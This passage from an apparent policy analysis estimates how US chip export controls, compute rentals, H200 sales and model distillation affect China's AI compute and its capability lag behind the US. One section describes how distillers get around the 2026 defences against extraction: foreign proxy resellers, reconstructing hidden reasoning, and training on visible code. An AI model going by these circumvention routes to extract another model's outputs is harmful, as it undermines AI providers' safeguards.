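*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a newer review, suggests that even the climate estimates miss an important response, the movement of investment. The modelled leakage rates it reviewed ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27, but many models assume that capital can't move. The review also pooled studies of what happened after emissions trading began, and found no significant effect on international trade in goods but a clear shift of investment towards places without carbon pricing. In China's pilot systems, companies redirected investment even though the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. A compute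 forecaster who looks only at chip shipments in the first year after a control could likewise miss the factories and data centres that the control has prompted.

Both reviews find less leakage when the policy covers more of the world's emissions. The AI Diffusion Rule was based on similar reasoning, since its worldwide tiers would have left Chinese customers fewer places to get compute. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule would also have required large US cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States.

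### Relocation, substitution and efficiency

Companies that lose access to chips can rent them in another country, buy different chips, or use the chips they have more efficiently. These responses take different amounts of time, and a later control can reverse some of them more easily than others.

Customers can relocate quickly because they can use the same chips in another country, as the rapid growth in Johor and on Batam in 2026 showed. There is much less data on other host countries, so forecasters can say little about how quickly they could replace Malaysia. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times expects middlemen to try Japan or Kazakhstan. A customer that moved there or to the Gulf would still be subject to the November rule, but would avoid the extra licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries and might be harder to find.

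Switching to Chinese chips is slower and gives buyers weaker hardware, but US officials cannot undo it by changing the rules for data centres. Blocking relocation also encourages this switch. Alibaba's chief executive said after the November rule that the company would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Forecasters will get total leakage wrong if they estimate it separately for renting and for domestic chips, then assume that each estimate will hold when the United States restricts both.

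Buyers can also switch to weaker American chips that remain legal. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card did a tenth of the work of an H100, the orders would equal more than 300,000 H100e.

More efficient methods are harder to count as leakage. DeepSeek published many of the methods it used to train its models cheaply, and Rhodium Group notes that developers outside China can use the same techniques on larger clusters. An improvement that both sides adopt leaves their compute ratio unchanged. Such an improvement matters more under a pause, because it lets a developer outside the pause reach a forbidden capability with fewer chips.

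Some responses to a control begin before it takes effect. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory because the press reported on the planned US restrictions six months in advance. A model in which the response begins only when the control takes effect will miss that stockpile.

Controls can also prompt investment that adds little usable compute. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be idle. It suggests that controls may have encouraged state-owned companies to buy chips for political reasons, though it calls the evidence weak. If controls did have this effect, a count of chips overstates leakage.

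### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The argument that controls strengthen foreign suppliers rests mainly on demand. China has promoted its chip industry since 2014 with an estimated $150 billion of public money, but Chinese buyers preferred foreign products because they were better. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls made foreign supply unreliable, which gave buyers their own reason to choose Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers gained revenue and customers who could help them improve. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment before the controls. Their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025.

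Nvidia has used a similar argument to defend its sales. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In April he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's large financial interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

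AI Frontiers argues that without US pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. The Chinese government would have added public money, and SMIC would probably have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, ahead of Samsung and Intel. Better tools would also have helped CXMT make high-bandwidth memory. Western companies would have invested less because they would have expected Chinese competition to reduce profits. On this account, Chinese production is growing quickly, but from a far lower level than it would otherwise have reached.

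AI Frontiers' counterfactual is plausible, but its figure for actual production was too low. It used a US official's forecast that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated four times as many, though much of that output depended on foreign parts.

These two arguments mostly concern different controls. AI Frontiers' counterfactual is about controls on chipmaking equipment, which directly slow Chinese factories. Huang is talking about controls on finished chips, which send customers to those factories. A government could accept both arguments and consistently sell China chips while refusing to sell it the machines to make them. American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) concludes that denying China EUV machines worked, but that Chinese companies are still acquiring and adapting older lithography tools. If so, Chinese factories could use those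 tools to help meet the extra demand that chip controls create.

While high-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck, higher demand at first mainly raises prices rather than output, and the resulting profits can pay for new capacity a few years later. Equipment controls can also give Chinese engineers work they would not otherwise have had. According to Rhodium Group, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers told their governments that if the companies had to stop servicing machines in China, engineers trained on those machines would take over the work.

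Controls may also reduce investment. Smaller Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and depend on releasing new models to raise money. If a chip shortage stops these releases, some of the companies could fail, which would eliminate their future orders for Chinese chips. Alibaba and Tencent might replace those orders, but not necessarily all of them.

Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that US policymakers already treated faster Chinese self-reliance as "a given" and accepted it as a downside of the controls. Whether the controls are worth this downside depends on how much faster Chinese production grows and how soon the country imposing them needs its lead.

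### The break-even time

Suppose a control removes a share s of the follower's compute at once but raises the growth rate of everything that remains by dg. Without the control, the follower has U₀e^(gt) after t years. With it, the follower has

(1 − s)U₀e^((g + dg)t).

The two paths meet when (1 − s)e^(dg × t) = 1, which gives the break-even time

t* = −ln(1 − s) ÷ dg.

The control leaves the follower with less compute until t* and more after it. The formula for t* has the same form as the one for the compute delay, but uses the extra growth instead of total growth. t* doesn't depend on today's stock or the original growth rate.

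| Share removed | dg = 0.05 a year | dg = 0.1 a year | dg = 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 years | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 40% | 10.2 years | 5.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 60% | 18.3 years | 9.2 years | 3.1 years |

These values of dg are hard to tell apart in practice. If compute would have doubled every 12 months, a dg of 0.1 shortens the doubling time to 10.5 months and a dg of 0.3 shortens it to 8.4 months. An analyst must be able to distinguish those doubling times to say whether a 40 percent cut backfires in two years or five.

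In the model, leakage rises over time, so a single leakage rate is misleading. With a 40 percent cut and a dg of 0.1, leakage is 16 percent after one year, 52 percent after three, and 100 percent at t*. An analyst who measured it after the first year would find a figure close to the average in the climate models and might wrongly expect it to stay there.

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* frames the policy question as whether transformative AI will arrive within two to three years or take a decade or more. For a 40 percent cut with a dg of 0.1, the control still helps at year three but has backfired by year ten. With a dg of 0.3, it has backfired by year two.

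Several changes to the model make a control look better. New factories take time to build, and if the extra growth starts two years late, every value in the table rises by two years. The follower also has to make up for lost computing time. When the break-even time is 5.1 years and the baseline doubles every year, the total compute available to the follower since the control began does not catch up until about year 6.4.

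Extra growth may also apply only to domestic chips, not to those the follower still smuggles or rents. If domestic chips make up a share d of its original compute, the break-even time becomes ln(1 + s/d) ÷ dg. With s at 40 percent, d at 30 percent and dg at 0.3, the break-even time is 2.8 years instead of 1.7.

The extra growth may not last. After a 40 percent cut, the remaining compute has to grow by an additional 67 percent to return to the baseline. A dg of 0.1 that ends after three years adds only 35 percent, so the control never backfires.

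### What evidence could show the extra growth?

The controls began in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, and Chinese production would have grown quickly even without the controls. The Chinese government had also been pushing for self-reliance for eight years. A comparison of Chinese output before and after 2022 includes growth from these other causes, so it overstates dg unless the equipment controls reduced output by more than these causes raised it.

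The rising share of Chinese chipmaking equipment also provides almost no evidence of how much faster AI chip production grew because of the controls. The share rose from 25 to 35 percent in one year, a growth rate of 0.34 that could be mistaken for support for the right-hand column of the table. It measures purchases of tools, and CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect equipment for older types of chip. Factories still have many foreign machines from earlier years.

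Investment plans made before a control would be better evidence. Suppose a memory maker had planned to expand output by 50 percent a year and raised this to 65 percent after the control. That would be a dg of about 0.1 for the company, if its equipment orders and construction matched the new plan and demand had not changed for other reasons. This method works only for controls that companies did not anticipate.

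Analysts could also compare products that the controls affected at different times. Restrictions on AI chips came in 2022 and those on high-bandwidth memory in late 2024. If controls cause localisation, investment in Chinese memory should have accelerated later than investment in logic chips. The climate studies that detected relocation often compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. Analysts could do the same for the November rule by comparing new Chinese leases in Malaysia with leases in countries where an exporter faces fewer requirements.

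Relaxing a control also provides evidence of its effects. If the ban on American chips was driving demand for Huawei's, allowing H200 sales should have reduced that demand. The United States allowed these sales in 2026, but Beijing did not let most of the chips in.

### The H200 sales

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated how many chips China could buy under the January 2026 rule, which capped sales at half of US shipments. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and CNAS assumed that 85 percent went to US customers, which put the cap at 850,000. Including a similar AMD chip raised the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, compared with an estimated 390,000 that Chinese factories would make in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated more than twice that production for Huawei alone. By that estimate, the cap would have roughly matched Chinese production instead of being more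 than twice as large.

Demand seemed sufficient, as IFP reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January. But Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter, and the government told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". CNAS suggests that this ambiguity may have helped Beijing by giving it leverage before a summit with President Trump, keeping orders flowing to Huawei, and leaving it free to stop US imports once Chinese suppliers were ready.

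By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, The Information had reported that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models, and that officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. That would protect Huawei in inference, where its chips compete best.

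Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters, or it had not yet sold many of the chips, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

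The baseline for projecting a ban's effect has to include the restrictions that the target government would impose itself. A forecaster who used only the US cap would have greatly overestimated the effect of restoring the ban. Suppose that China has 4 million H100e from other sources and that its compute doubles every year. If it would otherwise have imported 890,000 H200s, a ban that always removes the same share of its total compute delays its compute growth by 3.5 months. If Beijing would have allowed in only 200,000, the delay is less than a month.

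The episode also weakens Huang's argument, at least for 2026. Even with US permission, few American chips went into Chinese data centres, because Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers. Restoring the US ban would therefore have added little to dg. A critic of the controls could reply that Beijing became so wary of American chips only because of the earlier bans. CSIS quotes a Chinese view that escaping this "chokehold" matters more in the long run than temporary advances. One year of looser rules is not enough to tell what Beijing would have done without the earlier bans.

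The chips in Hong Kong may still offset part of a different control. If the November rule ended all of China's compute rentals, China would lose about 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of its compute, on ChinaTalk's figures. If Beijing then admitted 600,000 H200s that it would otherwise have kept out, the leakage rate would be 50 percent, even with no extra chips from Chinese factories. With compute doubling every year, the delay would fall from 3.9 months to 1.8.

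### Chips for China and chips for the United States

Selling chips to China can also reduce the leader's supply. IFP found weak evidence of this for H200s that Nvidia already had in stock, since most buyers had switched to newer models. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. New production is more likely to reduce the leader's supply because it uses scarce parts.

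An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 needs eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. Each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Selling the H200s to China therefore gives it 100,000 H100e and delays about 170,000 H100e for Nvidia's other customers.

The loss of 1.7 H100e for each H200 is a maximum because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase production. If a share e of the memory comes from additional production, the loss falls to 1.7(1 − e) H100e, which is less than China's gain once e exceeds about 41 percent. Some of the missing B200s would also have gone to countries other than the United States. If the United States would have received 75 percent of them, roughly its share of the world's AI compute, its loss is at most 1.3 H100e for each H200.

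The assumption was reasonable for 2026. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the high-bandwidth memory they could make that year, and their new factories will not reach mass production before 2027. In March, while Beijing was withholding approval, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia's comments in November also suggest that supply was still short. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that revenue would not be affected because of the backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, other customers will buy the chips that Chinese tenants can't use.

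Diversion changes the compute ratio much less than these figures suggest. With 26 million H100e in the United States and 4.6 million in China, the ratio is 5.7. If Nvidia made a million new H200s for China, China's gain alone would lower the ratio to 4.6. If the United States also lost the full 1.7 million H100e, the ratio would fall to 4.3. The United States would lose more compute than China gained, but the loss would be under 7 percent of US compute, while the gain would be 22 percent of China's. A projection that leaves out diversion therefore captures most of the change in the ratio, although it misses the harm to American companies that are waiting for chips.

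## From a compute gap to a capability gap

If Nvidia made a million H200s for China, the US compute ratio could fall from 5.7 to 4.3. To work out how much closer China's best models would come to American ones, a forecaster has to convert the ratio into a capability lag in months.

### Turning a ratio into months

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G every year, and that both sides have equally good algorithms on any given date. The follower's lag is then the time since the leader was at the follower's present level:

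lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(G).

IFP made a conversion of this kind for the 16-fold US advantage in training compute. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, it concluded from the past relation between compute and capabilities that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. The formula gives the same answer if G is about 13:

12 × ln(16) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 13 months.

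This growth rate is inferred from the two reported numbers, and IFP may have used a more complicated relation. If the compute behind frontier models quadruples every year, G = 13 means algorithms improve a little more than threefold a year. If compute only doubles, they must improve 6.5-fold.

The observed lag is about half as long. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These comparisons use public release dates. ChinaTalk's analyst adds about two months to the lag because American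 companies often keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do.

IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates closes about 6.5 months of China's 13-month lag. Halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio, whatever the value of G, so distillation would have the same effect as a fourfold increase in Chinese compute. 80,000 Hours uses the same comparison.

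The formula also shows why controls delay capability less than they delay compute. At G = 13, halving the follower's compute adds 3.2 months to the lag, whether the ratio was 5 or 50. If the November rule ended all renting, it would remove a fifth of China's compute and add about one month to the lag. For large clusters alone, where renting provides a third of the compute, it would add just under two months. The compute delays for those cuts were longer, about 4 and 7 months, because that measure ignores improvements in algorithms.

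Forecasters may also want to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines the gap similarly, as the time one country takes to match another's capabilities. That time depends on how fast the follower's compute grows. With a 16-fold compute gap and algorithms that improve 6.5-fold a year, the follower needs 10 months if its compute doubles every six months, 13 if it doubles every year, and 15 if it doubles every two years. Over a longer period, foreign growth matters more because it also changes the ratio between the two countries' compute.

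National totals may be the wrong input. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers why five times the compute should leave China only three to six months behind, and points out that both countries' chips are divided among many AI companies and other uses. At G = 13, a lag of three to six months corresponds to a compute ratio of 1.9 to 3.6. If the largest American developer has 15 percent of 26 million H100e and the largest Chinese developer has 30 percent of 4.6 million, the ratio between them is 2.8, compared with a national ratio of 5.7.

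### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The next table applies that range to three of the published US compute leads, assuming that hardware doubles every year.

| Compute ratio | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
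| 16 | 19 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 31 | 23 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Moving from the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress to the highest cuts the lag by a factor of 2.7, while raising the ratio from 6 to 31 less than doubles it. Studying algorithms may therefore improve an estimate of the lag in months more than counting chips would.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those near the bottom of the range track how well models predict text, so they mostly capture improvements in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Those near the top compare the first model to reach a benchmark score with later models that match it using less compute. These models benefit from improvements in later training stages and from better data, including the outputs of stronger models, and matching an old result with less compute is easier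 than reaching a new one.

Estimates of this second kind are closer to what a follower does, but they probably include some distillation. In the table, 60-fold progress and a ratio of 16 give a lag of 7 months, the same as the observed average. That rate already accounts for the whole observed lag, so a forecaster who uses it and then subtracts another 6.5 months for distillation would count distillation twice.

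### Why following costs less than leading

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a developer with little compute can keep up: innovating faster, copying innovations from the frontier, or using its rivals' models, for example to produce training data. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than its rivals.

Copying meets this condition because the leader has already run the experiments that failed. ChinaTalk calls the wider effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. Chinese companies can read about promising techniques in blog posts, hear about them from other researchers, or obtain them through espionage. They can also buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American companies paid a premium for them. With open-weight models, a developer can start from a trained network instead of repeating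 the pretraining. Most leading Chinese companies release their models this way, so they can also build on each other's work.

Distillation gives the follower access to results that the leader has not published. A developer prompts one model and trains another on its responses, choosing prompts that target particular skills (CNAS, 2026). Companies routinely use this method to make smaller versions of their own models. The controversy is about Chinese companies that collect the outputs of American models without permission.

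The savings are largest in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half of their compute on related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the successful solutions can skip much of the search for them. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, though matching a frontier model takes far more data.

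Chinese companies appear to be collecting data on that scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Distillation has also spread well beyond the leading labs. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found the practice in mainstream industrial use. Many of these projects aim to make small models that are cheap to run, so they are weak evidence about the lag at the frontier.

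### The 2026 defences against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses, so failed attempts still cost money. It says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies are reporting on their own defences. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result, which would be some evidence that its stated concern is sincere.

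Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards, and ChinaTalk describes several. Resellers in China offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding skills less well, because customers still see the model's code and most of its actions. A Chinese company can test the code and train on what works.

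The lag would not grow in proportion to the lost data, because the most useful examples may be a small part of that data. If the defences cut the value of distillation from a fourfold gain in compute to a twofold one, China's lag would rise from 6.5 months to just under 10. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, gives a similar estimate: the gap may grow from between three and six months to about nine.

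It will be hard to tell how much of any such increase comes from the new defences, because the November rule followed them by only a few weeks. A comparison of Chinese models before and after will measure the effect of both. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, while DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the restrictions on distillation.

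### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double, which is close to IFP's result. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation and sells the models they copy, so it has an interest in tighter restrictions.

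The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. But the formula also predicts a steady lag without any distillation, as long as the compute ratio and the growth rate stay constant. Better evidence of distillation would be a lag that grew after a company lost access to American models, or that was shorter for skills the company had distilled.

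Critics of the larger estimates focus on how developers use the data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the major gains in capability. It adds that Chinese companies could hire domestic experts to write the examples but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. If so, cutting off American outputs would raise these companies' costs more than it would lengthen their lag. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits vary widely between capabilities. A company without a full training process for a skill can gain a lot very quickly, while much other distillation only cleans and refines existing data.

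These positions are easier to reconcile for a particular skill than for average capability. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese companies have distilled most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps, and that they are also closest to American companies in this skill. MiniMax's campaign focused on agentic coding and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February.

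IFP's split is also sensitive to the starting ratio. At G = 13, with a ratio of 6 instead of 16, the predicted lag is 8.4 months, so distillation and the other advantages of following would have to account for only about two months. IFP also drew on DeepSeek's experiments instead of simply assigning the whole difference to distillation, but ChinaTalk describes such evidence as scarce. A range of two to seven months seems more defensible than a single figure of 6.5.

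tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second includes smuggled chips as well as distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage. A forecaster who already counts smuggled chips in the compute ratio must leave them out of this second part. The division matters most if American developers slow down, because the follower would then have fewer new models to learn from, and today's lag would be a poor guide to tomorrow's.

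Copying may also limit how far a follower can go. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation can keep closing the gap but can hardly produce a model that surpasses the original. In a projection, distillation should therefore shrink a positive lag but not turn it into a Chinese lead.

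### The compute needed to invent better algorithms

The conversion treats algorithmic progress as separate from compute, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025) studied how much they need in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

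The two measures can differ greatly. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed negligible operations but hardware with about 600 times the combined speed of that machine. A quarter of the innovations used negligible operations, often because they calculated the same result more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

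Barnett then found that about half of the original experiments would have fitted under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for such experiments.

Counting every innovation equally doesn't show how much progress would be lost. If the half of innovations still possible under the cap provided half of the gain in logarithmic terms, a threefold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.7-fold, and a tenfold improvement would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. Many people would call that a dramatic slowdown, but only an extremely tight cap would cause it. Progress would slow less if the innovations that need little compute were also the most valuable.

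Other limitations could make the compute estimates too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the large runs that confirm a method at scale, so the total compute behind an innovation may be much higher than reported. But researchers under a compute cap could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also omits innovations from closed models and from reinforcement learning, which now uses a large share of American companies' compute.

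The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need roughly 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might then slow progress, but China as a whole would have thousands of times as much compute. Export controls could still affect China's research by reducing how many experiments its companies can run. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who doubts that companies short of chips invent better software sooner than companies with plenty.

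### Larger clusters and more users

The formula assumes that a follower can turn a national stock of chips into a training run as easily as the leader can. This assumption is less likely to hold as runs get larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a run could need millions by 2030. A million H100s would be more than a fifth of the compute that IFP thinks China can use now, and many companies share that compute. A developer with a quarter of the chips can train for four times as long, but the longer run adds months of delay.

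Chip shortages also limit how many people can use a finished model. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, Moonshot admitted in 2025 that its Kimi K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid similar problems. The best Chinese model could therefore be only six months behind on a benchmark but available to far fewer people. If China has a sixth of the compute, it can run at most about a sixth as many copies of the same model on equally suitable chips. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that export controls affect an entire ecosystem more easily than any single training run.

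Developers also increasingly use existing models to improve new ones. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes a cycle in which reasoning models produce synthetic data, developers train stronger models on it, and those models produce better data. A shortage of chips for running models can therefore slow development of the next generation, even if the developer has a large enough cluster for pretraining.

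### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over AI research, a compute lead could affect algorithms much more strongly. Effective compute would then determine how many AI researchers a developer can run and how good they are. With C for hardware and A for algorithmic efficiency, a simple model is

growth rate of A = k × (C × A)^λ ÷ A^β.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next and the lead compounds. If λ is smaller, progress slows unless hardware keeps growing.

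In the following hypothetical case, the leader has five times the follower's hardware, neither side adds chips, and neither learns the other's methods. Both start with the same algorithms, and the leader's algorithms initially improve at a rate of threefold a year. λ is 0.5 in both columns.

| Years later | Ratio of effective compute, β = 0.3 | Ratio of effective compute, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
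| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 190 | 12 |

With β = 1, the ratio levels off at 25. With β = 0.3, the leader's efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years, so some physical limit must slow its growth before then. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first year, when a government would most want to know which one applies.

People who expect compounding can point out that automated researchers are software. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that models able to automate research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without another large training run. People who expect gradual returns can answer that experiments take time and hardware however many researchers propose them, and that the easiest discoveries come first. The rise in compute per innovation that Barnett found in 2025 is consistent with discoveries getting harder. But companies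 also had more compute to use in those years, so the trend does not show how much their experiments needed.

A lead can compound only while the leader keeps its methods and models secret. If the follower learned all of the leader's algorithms in the third year, both ratios in the table's last row would return to 5. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. A country that copied the weights of an automated researcher could start using it at once, though it could run fewer copies than the leader.

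Faster progress would also make a lag of a given length correspond to a larger gap in effective compute. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a 6.5-month lag corresponds to a fourfold gap. If growth rose to 100-fold a year, the same lag would correspond to a twelvefold gap, so a forecaster who tracked only the lag would miss a tripling of the leader's advantage.

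## Projected effects of US export controls to 2030

In late 2026, ChinaTalk and Rhodium Group, a research firm, published projections of how US controls will affect China's compute. ChinaTalk modelled only the November remote-access rule and expressed its effect as a compute delay. Rhodium Group compared two broader policies and expressed their effects as compute ratios. ChinaTalk's result depends most on how much Chinese compute rental the rule stops, while Rhodium Group's results depend as much on Chinese chip factories as on US policy.

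### How long the remote-access rule delays China

ChinaTalk counts the installed compute that Chinese companies can use in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The companies rent about a third of this compute abroad.

The largest unknown is the rule's effective reach, the share of rented compute that it stops. Reach accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Each additional 10 percentage points of reach adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require a reach of 50 to 55 percent. If the relation stayed linear, stopping all renting would delay China by 11 or 12 months.

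If "spread" here means variance, knowing exactly how well the rule worked would narrow the range of likely delays by only about 30 percent, because the width of the range depends on the square root of the variance. A forecaster would still be quite unsure of the delay.

### What the rule's reach depends on

ChinaTalk describes reach as a function of the rule's legal scope, the approval rate for licences, and leakage. The simplest version is a product:

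reach = share of renting in scope × share refused a licence × share that does not leak.

The inputs in the next table are invented, and it takes "a little over a month" as 1.1 months.

| In scope | Refused | Does not leak | Reach | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 85% | 73% | 8 months |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 44% | 5 months |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% | 2 months |

In the middle row, every factor is at least 70 percent, yet the rule stops less than half of the renting.

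ChinaTalk estimates that the rule covers nearly all visible large rented clusters. That estimate could be too high mainly because the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. If ByteDance used 69 percent of the capacity at those sites and officials accepted half of that use as recommendation, about a third of the capacity would be exempt.

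According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when someone uses the rented compute to train or supply models for Chinese companies. A front company could not avoid the rule by renting the chips itself and handing over the finished model. But the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and ChinaTalk warns in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Chinese tenants could move from Johor to the Washington suburbs.

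The approval rate is harder to estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not said what factors it will consider. Its processing times have risen steeply in recent years, according to ChinaTalk, and a delayed application has the same effect as a refusal until it is decided.

Sellers have a strong financial incentive to evade the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, or roughly 1 to 1.7 million H100e at the power conversion used earlier for rented sites. The smuggling network may therefore have already moved about as much compute as Chinese companies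 rent, and companies blocked from renting could turn to it.

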